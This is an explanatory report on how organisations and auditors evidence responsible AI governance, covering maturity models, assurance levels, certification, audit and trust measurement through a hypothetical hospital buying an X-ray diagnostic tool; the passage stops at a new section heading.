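# Trust as a measure of AI maturity: how organisations and auditors try to evidence responsible AI oversight

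## What does it mean to call an organisation's use of AI mature, trusted or assured?

AI governance is the set of policies, roles, processes and controls by which an organisation directs its development and use of artificial intelligence. Customers, regulators and the public increasingly ask organisations to show that their governance works, and organisations respond with maturity scores, certificates, audit reports and trust surveys. There is now a market for such evidence. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that more than 524 companies work in this market in the UK and that it added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The market's vocabulary comes from accountancy, product testing and software engineering. Each term has a fairly exact meaning in its original field, but that meaning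 tends to get lost when people apply the term to AI.

A hypothetical purchase shows the differences. A hospital wants to buy a tool that reads chest X-rays and marks those likely to show cancer, and asks the vendor to prove that the tool is well governed. The vendor sends:

- a maturity score, which places the company at level 3 of 5 on a scale of responsible AI practice
- a certificate that its management system for AI meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard
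- an audit report, in which an accounting firm states that it found nothing to suggest that the vendor's account of its release controls is materially wrong.

The radiologists' first question would be how often the tool misses a tumour. They cannot read the answer off any of these papers.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the hospital's willingness to rely on the tool or on the company behind it. Trustworthiness is whatever would justify that reliance, such as accuracy on the hospital's own patients or a vendor that quickly withdraws a faulty update. Either can exist without the other. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), uses "misplaced trust" for relying on a system that does not deserve it and "unjustified mistrust" for refusing to rely on one that does. In the hospital, misplaced trust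 means missed cancers, and unjustified mistrust also harms patients because a good tool goes unused. Justified trust requires both that the tool deserves reliance and that the hospital relies on it.

CDEI describes two obstacles. The first is finding out whether the system is trustworthy (an information problem), and the second is conveying the evidence to people who cannot repeat the work themselves (a communication problem). A polished document can solve the communication problem without solving the information problem. CDEI saw a risk of this in the 2021 market, where many services focused on whatever mattered most to a client's reputation.

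### Maturity

The maturity score describes the vendor as an organisation, so if the vendor sells two diagnostic tools, one excellent and one poor, both come with the same score.

The idea of scoring organisations in this way began with a buyer's problem much like the hospital's. As Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, recount, the US federal government needed a method for assessing its software contractors. In November 1986 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began to develop one. Its starting point was a five-stage grid that Philip Crosby had published in a 1979 book on quality management, and that engineers at IBM under Watts Humphrey had adapted to software. The institute released a short description and a questionnaire in 1987 and the full model in 1991. The model has five levels:

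1. **Initial.** Work is ad hoc, and success depends on individual effort.
2. **Repeatable.** Basic project management tracks cost, schedule and functionality, so that teams can repeat earlier successes on similar projects.
3. **Defined.** The organisation documents one standard process, and every project uses an approved version of it.
4. **Managed.** The organisation collects detailed measurements of its process and of product quality, and uses them for control.
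5. **Optimizing.** Those measurements, together with trials of new methods, feed continuous improvement.

Paulk and colleagues define maturity as the extent to which a process is "explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled, and effective". Effectiveness is the hardest of these to establish. An assessor can use a document to confirm fairly quickly that a process is defined, but needs results to confirm that it is effective.

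The levels assume that the quality of a product is "highly influenced by the quality of the process" that produces and maintains it, a premise stated in the Software Engineering Institute's *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3*, a 2010 successor to the model. Paulk and colleagues predicted, for example, that if ten projects of equal size all aim to deliver on 1 May, their average delivery date should move closer to 1 May as the organisation matures, and the spread around it should narrow. They also acknowledged that Level 1 organisations frequently built products that worked, though late and over budget, and that there were too few organisations at levels 4 and 5 to generalise about, so the institute had defined those levels largely by analogy with other industries. They added that unprecedented systems make results more variable even in a mature organisation, a caveat that applies to much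 of AI. Whether higher levels brought fewer defects is a separate, empirical question.

Maturity models for responsible AI (RAI) keep the stages of earlier maturity models but apply them to practices meant to make AI safe, fair, private, transparent and accountable. *RAI Maturity Model*, a catalogue entry from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists several. The software company Salesforce's model has four stages, from "ad hoc" to "optimized and innovative", close to the wording of the 1993 model. The Boston Consulting Group's stages run from "lagging" to "leading".

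### Assurance and its three parties

Assurance is an evaluation of a claim against stated criteria that gives others grounds for confidence in it. The formal version comes from accountancy. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial accounts, distinguishes:

- the responsible party, who answers for the thing under examination (the vendor)
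- the practitioner, who gathers evidence and expresses a conclusion (the accounting firm)
- the intended users, whose confidence the conclusion should raise (the hospital, if the report is meant for it).

Assurance also requires an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written conclusion. Without criteria, the accounting firm could give only its impression that the vendor was careful, and the hospital would have nothing to compare that impression with. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) says that without standards "we have advice, not assurance".

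*Three-party relationship*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), explains that either the responsible party or the users may hire the practitioner. In the hospital's case the vendor has presumably paid, so the practitioner's independence needs to be demonstrated. A firm that helped to design the release controls and then reported on them would be reviewing its own work. The hospital should also check whether it is one of the report's intended users. Companies sometimes publish assurance reports on their websites, and ICAEW warns that readers outside the engagement may not fully understand a report's purpose.

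In product testing, "party" has another sense and describes the relation between the checker and the thing checked. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's standard vocabulary, defines a first-party check as one that the organisation carries out on itself, even if a consultant does the work under its control. A buyer's own check is second-party. A third-party checker is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. If the vendor's staff filled in the maturity questionnaire, the score is first-party evidence, even if a consultancy's name is on the cover. A trial by the hospital's radiologists would be second-party evidence, and might be more informative than anything in the vendor's folder.

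### Limited and reasonable assurance

IAASB defines the two levels of assurance by how far the practitioner reduces the risk of giving an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for instance that the vendor's controls operated effectively throughout the year. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. The work must still raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

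For reasonable assurance on the X-ray tool, the firm might sample the year's software updates and trace each one to its test results and approval. For limited assurance, it might interview the release manager and look through a few records. A hurried reader could take much the same message from both reports. The hospital has a limited assurance report, and even if its conclusion is clean, there may be problems that the firm's procedures were too narrow to find.

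BusinessWorld's *What boards should demand from AI* recommends matching the level of assurance to the risk of the AI system, which would point to reasonable assurance for cancer diagnosis. In practice, management determines the type of engagement it needs, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. The company being examined therefore often chooses how thorough the examination will be.

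### Audit, certification and accreditation

"Audit" is the least settled of these words. ISO/IEC defines it as obtaining information about something and evaluating it objectively against requirements set beforehand. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses it more narrowly, for a check on a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment. The paper reserves "assurance" for a broader evaluation that also covers how the system was designed, built and deployed. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware advises against "AI audit", because auditors also use AI in ordinary financial audits, and notes that "assurance" is often a regulated term. The ISO/IEC sense is the most practical. In that sense, an audit is the work of collecting and judging evidence, whether for an assurance report, a certificate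 or a company's internal purposes.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that an organisation, product or person meets a standard. The certifier audits, reviews the findings, decides whether the standard is met and, if so, issues the statement. It then repeats its checks at intervals and may suspend or withdraw the certificate. Every certificate has a scope, which the hospital should read because it may leave out the team that built the X-ray tool. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

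Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial and works consistently. It gives the hospital better reason to believe that the certifier examined the vendor's management system properly, but it provides no further evidence about the X-ray tool. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* makes this point about ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for auditing AI management systems, which does not cover the assurance of individual AI systems. The International Accreditation Forum, the worldwide association of accreditation bodies that published *What is certification?* (2021), ceased operations on 1 January 2026, according to a notice on its website that refers visitors to Global Accreditation Cooperation.

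### The chain from policy to harm

The hospital has to make a series of inferences to conclude from the vendor's paperwork that patients are safe. Suppose the vendor's main safeguard is a rule about testing updates.

| Link | In the case of the X-ray tool | Evidence in the vendor's folder |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | A written rule requires tests on several patient groups before every update | Maturity score, certificate |
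| A control exists | The release software blocks an update until a named person approves the test results | Maturity score, certificate, audit report |
| The control operates | All year, no update went out without approval, and the approver read the results | Audit report, at limited strength; certificate, in part |
| The AI system behaves acceptably | On this hospital's scanners and patients, the tool misses few cancers and raises few false alarms | None directly |
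| Harm falls | Fewer patients suffer from wrong diagnoses than would have without these arrangements | None |

Oversight can fail at any step. A vendor may write the rule but never build the block that enforces it, or build the block but let managers override it before a sales deadline. The approver may sign without reading, and the records will still look perfect. Even an attentive approver may be reading results from tests that left out the older scanners this hospital uses.

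The maturity score gives its strongest evidence about policies and controls. A high level implies that the organisation applies its processes consistently, but how reliable that implication is depends on who did the scoring and what they looked at. The certificate covers much the same ground with an independent check, and the certifier will have seen some evidence of practice. Only the audit report deals mainly with operating effectiveness, which means whether a control works in practice over time rather than whether it is well designed on paper. A different audit, of the tool's accuracy, could have covered the fourth link, but the vendor did not commission one.

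From there on, the documents depend on a premise inherited from software engineering, that good process yields good products. Kim and colleagues' method examines both process and outcomes, and they applied it to two working systems, one of which helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They do not try to show that better process caused better outcomes, however, and acknowledge that rigorous validation would take long-term studies across different fields. The final link is harder still to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened under weaker governance. Outcomes also depend partly on how the radiologists work with the tool, which the vendor does not control.

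### Who relies on the evidence

Buyers need evidence about a particular product in a particular setting. According to CDEI, executives who procure AI need enough evidence from developers and vendors to be confident in deploying it. They must then account for the decision to their own boards, users and regulators, so the hospital's procurement team will pass on the vendor's folder, perhaps to people who know less about its limits. For its own decision, the team most needs the fourth link, and a local trial would supply more of that than a better certificate would.

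A hospital board oversees dozens of systems and cannot study each one. It needs to know who is responsible, whether the important controls work, and who has independently checked them and under what professional framework. Maturity scores appeal to boards because a board can track one number from year to year.

Regulators need evidence they can check against specific legal requirements, and the skills and powers to investigate what it is based on. A general statement of good practice is of little use to them unless they can trace it to a named system and a responsible company.

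CDEI's list does not include insurers, but their interest is easy to infer. An insurer that covers the hospital or the vendor against claims needs to estimate how often the tool will cause harm and how much each case will cost. The vendor's certificate would help to set the premium only if certified companies had fewer or smaller claims than comparable uncertified companies.

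## How do AI maturity models score an organisation, and can the scores be believed?

The X-ray vendor's maturity score put the company at level 3 of 5. To produce such a score, a model's designers first choose dimensions, the aspects of an organisation that the model covers, such as staff training or the monitoring of live AI systems. They then describe each level of each dimension, turn the descriptions into questions, assign points to the answers and combine the points, usually by averaging. Their choices at each step can change the result, and a buyer who sees only "level 3" cannot tell what they chose.

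### Building a model from interviews

*Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) describes its levels in words and does not combine them into a total score. The team, based at Microsoft, began the project because they could find maturity models for AI in general but none specific to responsible AI. In 47 interviews, they asked responsible-AI specialists and product staff, such as designers and data scientists, to describe practices they had seen and say which seemed more mature. They used these accounts to draft a list of dimensions. Then 56 Microsoft experts looked for gaps in the list and helped write the levels, through 23 focus groups, 17 interviews and written comments. About 90 people took part in all.

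The finished model has 24 dimensions, each with five levels: latent, emerging, developing, realizing and leading. Some dimensions, such as policy and tooling, depend on senior management. Others describe how teams work, for instance how early in a product's development they consider possible harms, or how they carry out tasks such as measuring a risk. The list also reflects who made it. The research team specialised in user experience, its interviewees included user-experience designers, and two dimensions cover how colleagues regard that profession and how ready its members are to work on AI.

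This method records the opinions of experienced people, most of them at one company, about good practice. Vorvoreanu and colleagues did not test whether organisations at higher levels build safer systems. When they published the model in May 2023, a pilot with Microsoft's own teams was still to come.

They advise against calculating an overall score, and their reasons apply to any model that has one. Some dimensions matter more than others, so level 5 in tooling does less for an organisation than level 5 in leadership and culture. Dimensions also depend on one another, so a high level in one may mean little if another is low. And the steps between levels are unequal, though an average treats them as equal. A company often has to create a process from nothing to leave level 1 or 2, but might only have to formalise an existing one to leave level 3 or 4.

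### Turning answers into a number

In *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) built a model that does produce total scores. The researchers, from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, used it in February and March 2024 to survey 1,000 companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. A senior executive answered for each company. Respondents needed some knowledge of their company's decisions about responsible AI, but the questionnaire accepted executives who had learned of the strategy only after others had settled it.

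The model has two scales. Organisational maturity covers eight components of a company's structures and processes: its governance model, risk management, risk identification, risk mitigation, monitoring, cybersecurity, sponsorship by senior leaders, and training. For each component the respondent picks one of five descriptions, which earn 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points. The descriptions for training run roughly as follows:

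- 0 points: the company offers no official training in responsible AI
- 25 points: individual projects arrange their own training
- 50 points: staff with responsible-AI duties receive general training
- 75 points: responsible AI is part of all AI training, and staff with such duties also receive training for their role, once
- 100 points: the same, except that the training for each role is ongoing.

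The organisational score is the average across the components.

Operational maturity concerns safeguards on the AI systems themselves. The respondent first selects from a list the risks relevant to the company's AI. Each selected risk brings up a set of safeguards. Reliability has six, including backup plans for failures and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour). Fairness has five, including tests of a system's performance for different demographic groups. For each safeguard, the respondent reports whether the company does not apply it, is assessing it, has used it ad hoc, is rolling it out or has it fully in operation. Full operation earns 100 points and every other answer earns 0, so the average is the percentage of relevant safeguards that are fully in operation.

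Both scales use the same brackets:

| Level | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | 0 to 12.5 |
| 2. Assessing | 12.5 to 37.5 |
| 3. Determined | 37.5 to 62.5 |
| 4. Managed | 62.5 to 87.5 |
| 5. Optimized | 87.5 to 100 |

The boundaries lie halfway between the points for neighbouring answers, so in effect a company's total rounds to the nearest level.

Most companies were at the Managed level on the organisational scale, and 9% were at Optimized. Operational scores were much lower, with a mean of about 35. Only 0.8% of the 1,000 companies reached Optimized on the operational scale, and 7% had no safeguard fully in operation. No company reached the top level on both scales. Reuel and colleagues interpret these results as a gap between planning and execution, and warn that companies may appear better prepared than they are.

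The gap is plausible, since a plan is easier to write than to carry out, but the scoring rules exaggerate it. A company still rolling out a risk-management framework earns 75 points for that component, while one still rolling out a safeguard earns nothing for it. A company at the roll-out stage in everything would therefore look fairly well governed on one scale and unprotected on the other. It is also unsurprising that no company reached the top level on both scales. Only eight companies reached the top operational level and 9% reached the top organisational level, so if the scales were unrelated, fewer than one company, on average, would reach both.

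The questionnaire counts a safeguard as fully operational if the company requires it for all relevant AI systems. A company whose engineers often ignore that requirement could still truthfully give the highest answer, so the operational score is little evidence that the safeguards operate in practice.

Those answers date from early 2024, and later surveys suggest slow movement since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting responsible-AI policies, but that progress is uneven and slower than AI deployment. In Australia, Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), a government-sponsored survey of 418 organisations, gives an average score of 43 out of 100. That is one point lower than in 2024, although the share of organisations in the top band rose from 8% to 12%. The Australian scores cannot be combined with Reuel and colleagues'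 to show a trend, because the questions and scoring differ. Both surveys have the same weakness as McKinsey's AI Trust Maturity Survey, because they rely on companies' answers about themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose that the X-ray vendor scores itself on Reuel and colleagues' model. Its organisational answers are these:

| Component | The vendor's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Governance model | Runs across the company and extends to suppliers and partners | 100 |
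| Risk management | The company is rolling out a framework for AI risks | 75 |
| Risk identification | A structured approach is in full operation | 75 |
| Risk mitigation | A comprehensive set of techniques, with checkpoints and reviews | 75 |
| Monitoring | Continuous, with an active search for new risks | 100 |
| Cybersecurity | Existing policies, applied to AI incidents case by case | 50 |
| Sponsorship | Senior leaders take full responsibility and lead the work | 75 |
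| Training | General training for staff with responsible-AI duties | 50 |

The vendor's points total 600, which divided by eight gives 75, so it is at the Managed level. On the operational scale, the vendor is scored on 20 safeguards, determined by the risks it has named. Five are fully in operation, so its score is 25, which is level 2, Assessing.

The following year, the vendor changes nothing about its products or practices, but decides that a few risks are no longer relevant, including discrimination between groups of patients. This removes eight safeguards from the count, none of which was in operation. The vendor now has five of the remaining 12 safeguards in operation, which gives it a score of 42 and lifts it to Determined, level 3 of 5. The score in the hospital's folder could have come about this way.

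A more conscientious vendor would score lower. If it had instead discovered an additional risk with eight safeguards, and put one of them into operation straight away, it would have had six of 28 safeguards in operation. Its score would have fallen from 25 to 21, even though patients were slightly better protected.

In the survey, each additional risk that a company named was associated with an operational score about 0.65 points lower. Reuel and colleagues suggest that companies struggle with the complexity of managing many risks at once. Companies may also score lower because they deal first with the risks they know best, so each further risk adds safeguards they have yet to build. The effect is small, since a company that named five more risks than another would score only about three points lower. Selective naming of risks therefore probably explains little of the variation in the survey,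 where respondents were anonymous and had no product to sell. The vendor has a stronger motive to leave risks out. An assessor could prevent this by setting a fixed list of risks for each type of product, so that the maker of a diagnostic tool could not leave out discrimination.

### When an average conceals a missing control

Averaging can hide a serious gap even if every answer is honest. Suppose the vendor gives the highest answer for seven of the eight organisational components and the lowest for monitoring, meaning it has no specific process for watching its systems after release. Its average would still be 87.5, exactly on the boundary between Managed and Optimized. If an update caused the tool to miss tumours in images from older scanners, nobody at the company would be looking for the problem.

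Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose a formula that limits how far strong areas can make up for a weak one. Their model is for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little or no human intervention. It scores four layers of control from 0 to 1: the individual agent, groups of interacting agents, human supervision, and the running of the whole fleet. The weakest layer then receives most of the weight:

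score = 0.6 × lowest layer + 0.4 × average of all layers

In their example, an enterprise scores 0.75, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 on the four layers. The plain average is 0.56, but the formula gives 0.375, which is a full level lower. The formula also gives more credit for improving the weakest layer. Raising that layer from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 0.175 to the score, while raising the first layer from 0.75 to 1 adds 0.025, although both changes have the same effect on the average. The same weights would lower the score of the vendor without monitoring from 87.5 to 35, which is level 2.

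The choice of 0.6 is a judgement, and strictness has drawbacks. When Telukunta and colleagues applied the formula to 35 publicly described deployments of AI agents, all 35 landed in the lowest level because none showed any control over how agents interact. Twenty-eight had identical scores on every layer. The assessors counted any control without documentary evidence as absent, and companies seldom publish such details, so low scores may reflect poor disclosure as much as poor practice. Buyers may find it simpler to ask for the separate scores behind the total and set a minimum for the ones that matter most.

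### Do organisations describe themselves accurately?

No formula can correct for inaccurate answers. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge several ways a survey like theirs can go wrong. Respondents may give answers that make them look good (social-desirability bias), and companies that are proud of their programmes may be more willing to take part than those that have neglected them. Answers are also subjective, and some questions had no "not applicable" option. The researchers tried to limit these effects, for example by keeping respondents anonymous and reversing the direction of some questions. A questionnaire that a vendor fills in for a customer has none of these safeguards, and the vendor has a commercial reason to rate itself generously.

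An honest executive may also not know the answer. The head of a large company can say with confidence that a training programme exists, but is less likely to know whether the engineers in one subsidiary test their models for bias.

The Australian index allows a partial check, because Fifth Quadrant asked the same people how well their organisation performs and what it has actually done. The index covers 45 practices in five dimensions. A practice earns two points if the organisation has implemented it, one if it is planned, and none otherwise. Each dimension is then scaled to 20 points out of 100, however many practices it contains. A completed practice therefore adds about 3.3 points in the dimension for explaining and contesting decisions, which has six practices, but only about 1.5 in accountability and oversight, which has 13.

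Credit for plans has a larger effect. An organisation that planned all 45 practices but had carried out none would score 50, which falls in the "Implementing" band. A real organisation is unlikely to be so extreme, but plans clearly raise the published scores. Organisations in the Implementing band averaged 57 points and had implemented 18 or 19 practices, about 41% of the list. Across all 418 organisations, the figures for the four bands imply an average of around 14 completed practices, or 32%, while the average score was 43.

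On human oversight, 58% of respondents rated their organisation 8 or more out of 10 for making sure that people can control the AI or intervene when something goes wrong, but only 23% said it had implemented specific oversight and control measures. Fifth Quadrant calls the general gap between confidence and implementation the most significant finding of the 2025 index.

The comparison overstates the gap in this case. The 23% refers to measures for AI that learns by itself or acts autonomously, which an organisation that uses a fixed model to sort invoices may not need. The 37% who had mechanisms for people to intervene in critical AI decisions are a closer match, and using that figure narrows the gap from 35 points to 21. The survey shows a similar discrepancy between two questions that are more alike. At least three in four respondents agreed that their organisation had a timely process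 for people to challenge its AI systems or their outcomes, yet only 36% reported that it had developed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions.

The pattern suggests that people answer more generously when a question is general than when it asks whether a specific thing exists. A maturity questionnaire that uses terms like "comprehensive" and "fully operational" will therefore tend to produce higher scores than one that asks whether a named employee can switch off a named system. The same people gave both sets of answers in a 15-minute online survey, so comparing the two sets shows only that some answers are hard to reconcile. An observer would have to visit the organisations to find out which are true.

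More recent figures come from an online version of the index, which nearly 250 organisations used to assess themselves. In Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, the company reports an average of 44 for this group. It argues that two samples within a point of each other make this a fair reading of the national picture. Beneath the average, however, the samples differ considerably:

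| | 2025 survey | Online self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 43 | 44 |
| Organisations in the lowest band | 17% | 31% |
| Organisations in the highest band | 12% | 21% |
| Engaged business leaders on responsible AI | 28% | 53% |
| Reviewed training data and algorithms for bias | 41% | 32% |
| Had oversight measures for self-learning or autonomous AI | 23% | 17% |

The similar averages look more like coincidence than confirmation. Even if the samples had matched in every row, that would have shown only that the questionnaire gives consistent results, which it could also do if everyone exaggerated equally.

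Fifth Quadrant also concludes that the organisations in the online group are not overstating their progress. They rated their own ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10 on average, which the company considers close to their measured maturity of 44 out of 100. But the two figures have no common unit, and both come from the organisations themselves, so one cannot confirm the other. In the 2025 survey, respondents with almost the same average maturity score rated their capability to build responsible AI at 7.4.

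Even an accurate score can mislead a reader who takes a high score as a sign of low risk. In the 2025 survey, Fifth Quadrant found an average score of 58 among organisations with the riskiest uses of AI, such as recruitment, and 34 among those with the least risky. Organisations have good reason to take more precautions when more can go wrong, but one with a higher score may still be more likely to cause serious harm than one with a lower score.

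### A questionnaire about human oversight

*trustSense* (Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that specifically measures the maturity of human oversight. It has separate questionnaires for technical teams, for people who use AI in their work, such as clinicians, and for cybersecurity staff. In a fourth questionnaire, investigators describe likely attackers. Most questions for the three kinds of team concern the group's character. Twelve dimensions apply to all three, including proactivity, resilience, integrity, motivation and openness to outside intervention, and a thirteenth covers technical skills specific to the role. All dimensions carry equal weight. A small team discusses its answers and its manager submits one agreed response, while members of a larger team answer anonymously and the tool averages the results.

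These qualities probably help people supervise AI, but they don't show that people supervise it well. Kioskli and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act expects people to be able to interpret a system's outputs correctly and to intervene or override it when needed. A conscientious, well-motivated radiologist may still accept a wrong reading from the X-ray tool at the end of a long shift. Measuring how often that happens would require testing whether reviewers catch errors, rather than asking teams to describe themselves.

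To validate the tool, the developers first had practitioners from healthcare, media, shipping and cybersecurity review the questions in workshops, then revised the wording, structure and scoring. This gives some reason to think that the questions are clear and relevant. Next, the developers wrote scripts that answered the questionnaires as simulated teams at different stages of maturity. Scores rose with the simulated team's maturity, and the advice changed accordingly. This is a useful software test because it shows that the tool processes answers as its designers intended. But it could show little or nothing about oversight, because the developers themselves had decided which answers a mature team would give.

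Only the last part involved a real organisation, a mid-sized European healthcare provider with an AI-assisted diagnostic tool. The technical team scored 3.9 out of 5 and the cybersecurity team 3.5. The technical team was weaker in resilience and openness to intervention. The cybersecurity team was weaker in motivation and commitment, which Kioskli and colleagues attribute to workload fatigue. Management responded with training workshops and mentoring. Three months later the teams assessed themselves again, and their scores on the weak dimensions had risen by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

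The pilot shows that a hospital-like organisation can use the tool and that managers may act on the results, but the improvement in scores is harder to interpret. The workshops may have made the teams more resilient. They may equally have taught staff what a resilient team is supposed to say, or left them feeling that their effort deserved a higher rating. Low scores also tend to move towards the average when a measurement is repeated, and the reported gains were in the dimensions that had started low. The pilot had no untrained comparison group, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Kioskli and colleagues do not report how many people answered.

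The clinicians who used the diagnostic tool were not among the respondents, although trustSense has a questionnaire for people in their position. The two scores therefore describe only the teams that built and protected the system. Clinicians see the AI's suggestions and decide whether to follow them, so they are best placed to overrule the system in an individual case.

Kioskli and colleagues acknowledge that the tool relies on self-reports, that its statistical validation across sectors is incomplete, and that little evidence so far links maturity with outcomes such as fewer incidents. They plan trials at several sites and want to compare scores with system and incident logs. They all work for trustilio, the company that makes the tool, so independent trials would be especially valuable.

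A related framework for rating the risks of AI systems already uses maturity scores to adjust a system's risk rating, which assumes the scores are accurate. The rating drops one step, for example from high to medium, if the team's maturity is medium or better, and rises one step otherwise. A self-assessment can therefore make a system appear less dangerous, and might lead an organisation to apply weaker controls than it otherwise would.

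### Scores for improvement and scores for buyers

People who design maturity models can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that they never meant the scores as proof. Vorvoreanu and colleagues call their model a map for guidance and reject its use as a "measurement tool for punitive purposes". They consider it more important for a team to discuss how to reach the higher levels than to establish its current one. They suggest that leaders and staff both assess every dimension, and they treat disagreement as useful information. If executives think that risk reviews work well and engineers do not, for example, averaging the two opinions would hide the difference.

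For that purpose, self-assessment has advantages. It is cheap, it involves the people who know the work, and they have less reason to exaggerate if nothing depends on the answer. Even a questionable scoring rule does limited damage when the team using it knows how it arrived at its answers. In the healthcare pilot, the first assessment prompted managers to train people who had hardly rehearsed their contingency plans, whatever the 0.3 to 0.4 points mean.

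The defence no longer holds when a vendor shows its level to a hospital, or when a manager's bonus depends on it. The people who answer then have a reason to aim for a high number, and they become less candid, which makes the exercise less useful. A company could keep its frank self-assessment internal and give buyers evidence that an outsider has checked.

A score can at least come with a description of its origin. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, permits self-assessment but requires the result to be labelled as first-party. Its rules also call for the date, the version of the method, a range, and the share of ratings based on each grade of evidence. If the X-ray vendor had followed such rules, the hospital could have seen whether "level 3" came from an outside assessor or from the vendor itself.

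### Checking the answers against documents

A more demanding method is to check people's answers against evidence. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, did this at a multinational with more than 50 business units. The team, which included some of the researchers behind the 1,000-company survey, adapted that survey's dimensions but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open ones. Staff in legal, technical and management roles answered in writing, and the researchers followed up with interviews. They then compared the answers with internal policies, development workflows and the documentation of individual AI systems. The project ran from June 2024 to May 2025 and produced a report on each dimension, with strengths, gaps and recommendations.

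The findings show that a single answer about a company can hide much of what happens inside it. The company's responsible AI charter formally applied to every unit, but units interpreted it according to their own priorities, and its influence depended heavily on personal relationships and local enthusiasts. Some units included fairness measures when they evaluated their models, while others looked only at performance. The company had developed tools for assessing fairness, but teams were often unsure which measures mattered for their application. High-risk projects often had no single route for staff to raise concerns, and units sometimes dealt with incidents without telling the rest of the company.

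An executive who had to choose one of five descriptions for this company could have justified several, because the charter suggests a fairly high level while the practice in some units suggests a low one. A better average would not have helped much, since the unit that ignores fairness may be the one whose system affects the most people.

This method also has weaknesses. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues had no direct access to system data or code and did not test how well any model performed, and they present their results as insights into practice, not as conclusions about compliance. The company's own representatives chose which AI applications to review, although they gave priority to frequently used and high-risk ones. Several of the researchers work for the luxury-goods group LVMH, so the study was a collaboration between outsiders and insiders. It was also framed as a learning exercise.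 The researchers observe that people become defensive when they feel judged, so an assessor who needs a verdict for a buyer may hear less than these researchers did.

Telukunta and colleagues set a stricter rule for assessments with their model. Interviews may help an assessor find a document but cannot replace it. Two assessors score the evidence independently, record which controls they counted and review the documents together if their scores differ by more than one band. These requirements make it harder for a confident manager to talk the score up. They also favour organisations that write everything down, so a small vendor with careful engineers but little paperwork would score badly.

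In Kim and colleagues' method, outside experts collect the data, code and AI models as well as governance documents. They then rate each stage of a system's development against a matrix whose levels run from basic to industry-leading. For the X-ray tool, an assessor could check whether the test results included the older scanners that this hospital uses. Such an assessment requires time, expertise and a vendor willing to share its code, which helps explain why questionnaires remain so common.

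None of these studies scored the same organisations both from their own answers and from independent evidence. That comparison would be the most direct way to find out how much self-reporting inflates maturity scores, and whether the scores still rank organisations correctly.

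## How is trust in AI measured, and does it follow trustworthiness?

Researchers and pollsters report several different things as "trust": what people feel about a system, how far they act on its output, and whether the system or its maker has qualities that deserve reliance. The X-ray tool could do well on one of these and badly on the others. Users' trust in a company's AI may seem a fairer measure than the company's score of its own maturity, because the company has an interest in the result, and some maturity models already include trust. *A Maslow-Inspired Hierarchy of Engagement with AI Model* (Ogot, 2025) sets out eight levels of engagement with AI, in which people and organisations build basic trust at the lower levels before taking on more ambitious work.

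### Attitudes

Most researchers measure trust in AI with questionnaires. They most often use the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. It has 12 statements, seven about trust and five about distrust, and people rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers usually adapt it by replacing "the system" with "the AI", so one item reads "I am confident in the AI". Even small wording changes can affect the answers, but few researchers check whether the adapted scale still works.

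In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested the trust scale with 1,485 US residents. Each participant watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked properly in one video and failed in the other. The failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants filled in the scale after each video.

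People answered related items consistently, with the trust items scoring 0.94 and the distrust items 0.88 on a measure of consistency that runs up to 1. The researchers then tested whether the 12 items measure one thing or two. Jian, Bisantz and Drury had treated distrust as the opposite of trust, but a statistical model with two separate factors fitted the answers better, although it still missed one of the usual targets for a good fit. The two scores had a correlation of −0.70, so people who trusted an AI more usually distrusted it less. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, because an average of all 12 items could hide that a user is both confident in a system and wary of it.

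Finally, they compared the scores for working and failing AI. The difference accounted for about 45% of the variation in trust ratings, which is a very large effect. This suggests that trust does follow trustworthiness, at least when anyone can see the failure. People can tell without training that 50 is less than 5,000. But when the X-ray tool misses a tumour, the scan looks like a healthy one to the patient, who would have no reason to lower the rating.

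### What the public surveys show

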